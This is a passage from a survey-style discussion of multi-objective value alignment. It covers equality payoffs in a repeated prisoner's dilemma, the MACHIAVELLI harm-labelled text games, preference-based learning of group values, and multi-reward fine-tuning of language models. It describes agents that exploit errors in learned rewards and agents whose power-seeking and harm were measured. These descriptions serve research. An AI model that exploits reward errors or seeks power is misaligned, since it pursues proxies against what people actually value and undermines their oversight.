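A precise definition of a value can also permit outcomes that few people would want. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, studied two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who may care about equality or about personal gain. Each earns 6 per round if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the other earns nothing. After each round, equality is

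$$1-2\,\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{x_1+x_2},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the players' total earnings so far. Personal gain runs from −1 for earning nothing in a round to 1 for earning 9. Instead of training agents, Montes and Sierra sampled 10,000 ten-round games for each pair of strategies and looked for pairs from which neither player would want to deviate.

When both players care about equality and each cooperates with a fixed probability, it is an equilibrium for both to always defect, because they then earn the same amount. Always cooperating is also an equilibrium and earns each player twice as much, but both outcomes score the same on the measure of equality.

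Montes and Sierra also report that any pair of equal cooperation probabilities is an equilibrium, which isn't quite right. If one player cooperates 90% of the time, an exact calculation gives the other an average equality score of about 0.83 for always cooperating and 0.78 for also cooperating 90% of the time. Always cooperating scores higher because it makes the two players more likely to choose the same action in a given round.

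If one player cares about gain and the other about equality, the only equilibrium with fixed probabilities is for both to defect. The gain-seeking player always does better by defecting, and the other defects too to keep their earnings equal. If both cooperated instead, the gain-seeking player's score would rise from −1/3 to 1/3 and the other's would stay at 1.

The result changes if the player who cares about equality can use tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The player who cares about gain then does best by always cooperating. Caring about equality therefore leads to cooperation only if the player can remember and respond to what the other does. Without that memory, both players defect.

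### Text games scored for points and harm

Text games offer many more ways to cause harm than grid worlds do. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes. Labels on the scenes record ethical violations, harm to others' well-being and attempts to gain power, so an agent receives points for reaching its goals and separate scores for the harm it does on the way.

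Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically. They tried to reduce it by instructing language models to act morally, and by penalising actions that a model predicted would be harmful. They concluded that agents could improve on both measures at once. The agents date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would play.

A fall in harm is hard to interpret without knowing how many points the agent earned, since an agent that does nothing in a game harms nobody. It is more useful to compare agents that earn similar points. The labels also determine what counts as harm, so training an agent to avoid labelled harms would give it no incentive to avoid harms that the labels missed.

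### Learning the values from people's choices

If handwritten rewards are unreliable, rewards can be learned from people instead. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) does this for a society whose members roughly agree on what each value means but disagree on how much each one matters.

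In one method, people compare pairs of behaviours, saying which is better on each value and which they prefer overall. Their answers about each value are used to train a shared reward function for that value. The method uses their overall preferences to sort them into clusters, each with its own weights on the values. It repeatedly assigns each person to the cluster that best predicts their choices, then adjusts the weights and rewards. It also trains a separate policy for each cluster, and people compare new behaviours as the policies develop.

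The researchers tested the method on simulated people in two environments. In one, 15 firefighters with five sets of weights balance professionalism against saving lives by any means. In the other, 28 people with 14 sets of weights want a car to reach its destination, protect pedestrians and avoid bumpy roads. The table compares the method with a version that uses only the initial comparisons, and with PbMORL, an earlier method that learns policies for many weights without looking for clusters. Agreement is the share of people's overall choices that the learned weights and rewards reproduce. Utility loss is how far the policies for the chosen clusters fall short of reference policies trained on the true rewards, in the worst case over possible weights.

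| Method | Firefighters: agreement | Firefighters: utility loss | Car: agreement | Car: utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial comparisons only | 91.5% | 46.7 | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 1.2 | 89.0% | 1.8 |
| New method | 96.8% | 0.2 | 90.8% | 1.5 |

The new method did best on every measure here, although the difference in utility loss for the car is well within the variation between runs. It found four or five clusters of firefighters, close to the true number of five. For the car, it found only four to six clusters among 14 sets of weights.

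The first row is the clearest evidence in these experiments that agents can go wrong by following a slightly inaccurate reward. For the firefighters, the rewards learned from the initial comparisons matched people's judgements on about 86% of comparisons for each value, and the weights reproduced 91.5% of overall choices. Yet the policies trained on those rewards were useless, with a hypervolume of zero, against 40.5 for policies trained on the true rewards. Training reinforces any behaviour that the learned reward function scores highly, including behaviour unlike anything in the data, where the function may be badly wrong.

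Asking people about the agent's new behaviour largely solved this problem, because their answers corrected the rewards the agent was about to exploit. This addresses the worry about errors well, provided people are available to answer and can recognise what is wrong. The simulated people could always recognise what was wrong because they judged behaviour by a known formula.

Some values were still much harder to learn than others. In the car environment, the learned reward matched people's judgments in about 88% of comparisons for safety but only 75% for comfort. A policy that gives comfort a large weight would often optimize for something its users don't mean by comfort. Fewer than half of the weights chosen for clusters of firefighters led to policies exactly on the true Pareto front. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, along with the number of questions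 it requires.

The method's agreement score is an average over people, so it can be high even when the method serves one person badly. If the method reproduced none of one person's choices in a society of 28, average agreement would fall by less than four percentage points.

### Fine-tuning language models on several rewards

Developers of language models often train one model for everyone, so they have to combine the rewards. Suppose separate functions $r_1,\dots,r_d$ score a reply $y$ to a request $x$ on values such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The standard method based on weights maximises

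$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the last term penalises the model $\pi$ for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model gives each reply a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big).$$

Suppose someone asks a question with a risky answer, and the model can answer fully, refuse or give cautious advice. These replies score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) on helpfulness and harmlessness, the same numbers as the robot's driving modes in light traffic. The starting model gives each reply a third of the time, and $\beta=1$.

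| Rule | Full answer | Refusal | Cautious advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| Weight of 0.6 on harmlessness | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Max-min on average scores | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| Max-min on each reply | 15% | 15% | 69% |

The penalty makes the model's behaviour change gradually with the weights, whereas the robot switched abruptly from one mode to another. But cautious advice still becomes less common than it was before training, and disappears as $\beta$ shrinks, because no weights give it a higher score than both alternatives.

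Changing the weights on the rewards normally means training the model again. *Rewarded soups* (Ramé et al., 2023) avoids this by training one copy of the model on each reward, then averaging the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wants. This takes much less computation, but the averaged model only approximates the one that training on the weighted sum of rewards would produce.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead train a single model for the worst-off group. Like Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, they sort people into groups by their preferences and learn a reward for each group. The model then maximises

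$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$. In effect, training raises the weight of whichever group is doing worst. With Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, Chakraborty and colleagues report that this improved win rates by more than 16% on average over standard training, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without making the majority worse off. That is good evidence that a single averaged reward can neglect a minority, but a gain for everyone is unlikely when the groups want incompatible things.

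The same formula can protect the worst-off objective instead of the worst-off group. It then applies max-min to average scores, so it gives the same result as equal weights in the table. The model is as helpful as it is harmless on average, but it chooses at random whether to answer a risky question fully or refuse it, so a user who asks one question would rarely consider the reply balanced. Taking the lower score of each reply before averaging, as in ESR, makes cautious advice the most common reply. Developers who want every reply to be balanced therefore need to apply the rule to each reply, and good averages on both rewards don't show that individual replies are balanced.

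The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits how far training can exploit errors in the rewards, though it limits how much training can improve the model too. It doesn't ensure that the model keeps abilities that the rewards don't measure. The larger model trained with PROSPER had a lower truthfulness score, which may be a loss of this kind.

### Whether values are preference functions

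Adding objectives and correcting the rewards both assume that some list of functions would capture what people value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values, and that a utility function does not allow for the possibility that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

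The objection that values may lack a common measure is much stronger against a single utility function than against a payoff vector. Pareto dominance does not rank (4, 0) against (0, 4), so a payoff vector can describe two values without implying that either can be converted into the other. An agent still has to act, however, and its choice favours one value. A defender of the vector approach can reply that people face the same problem, and that the vector at least shows what the agent gave up.

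The objection about meaning is harder to answer. The equality function in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is precise, but it gives shared poverty the same score as shared prosperity. One can add an objective for total earnings, and then another for whatever that misses, but someone has to notice each gap, and people do so by using an understanding of equality that isn't in the functions. Learning the functions from comparisons uses that understanding, but the function for comfort in the car experiment shows how much can be lost.

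Standards also work differently from weighted rewards. In the rubbish game, an ethical weight of 0.71 makes the penalty for pushing rubbish onto someone equal to 7.1 points of individual reward. An agent would do so if it saved more than about seven steps, while a person who accepts the rule wouldn't usually weigh it against the time saved. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose the weight so that breaking the rule is never worthwhile in their game, but it could be on a different map. Giving the ethical objective strict priority or setting a threshold for it comes closer to how a rule works, and both fit within the multi-objective approach.

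Negotiated standards don't remove the need for trade-offs either. An assistant's role includes being helpful and avoiding harm, and the standards must cover questions that call for both. To train a model to follow the standards, developers also have to score its behaviour, which brings back the problem of inaccurate rewards. The critique is a good reason to let people revise the list of objectives and to keep asking them about the agent's behaviour. It is a weaker reason to stop using preference functions in narrow tasks, such as carrying bottles, where people can agree on what counts as harm and check the result.
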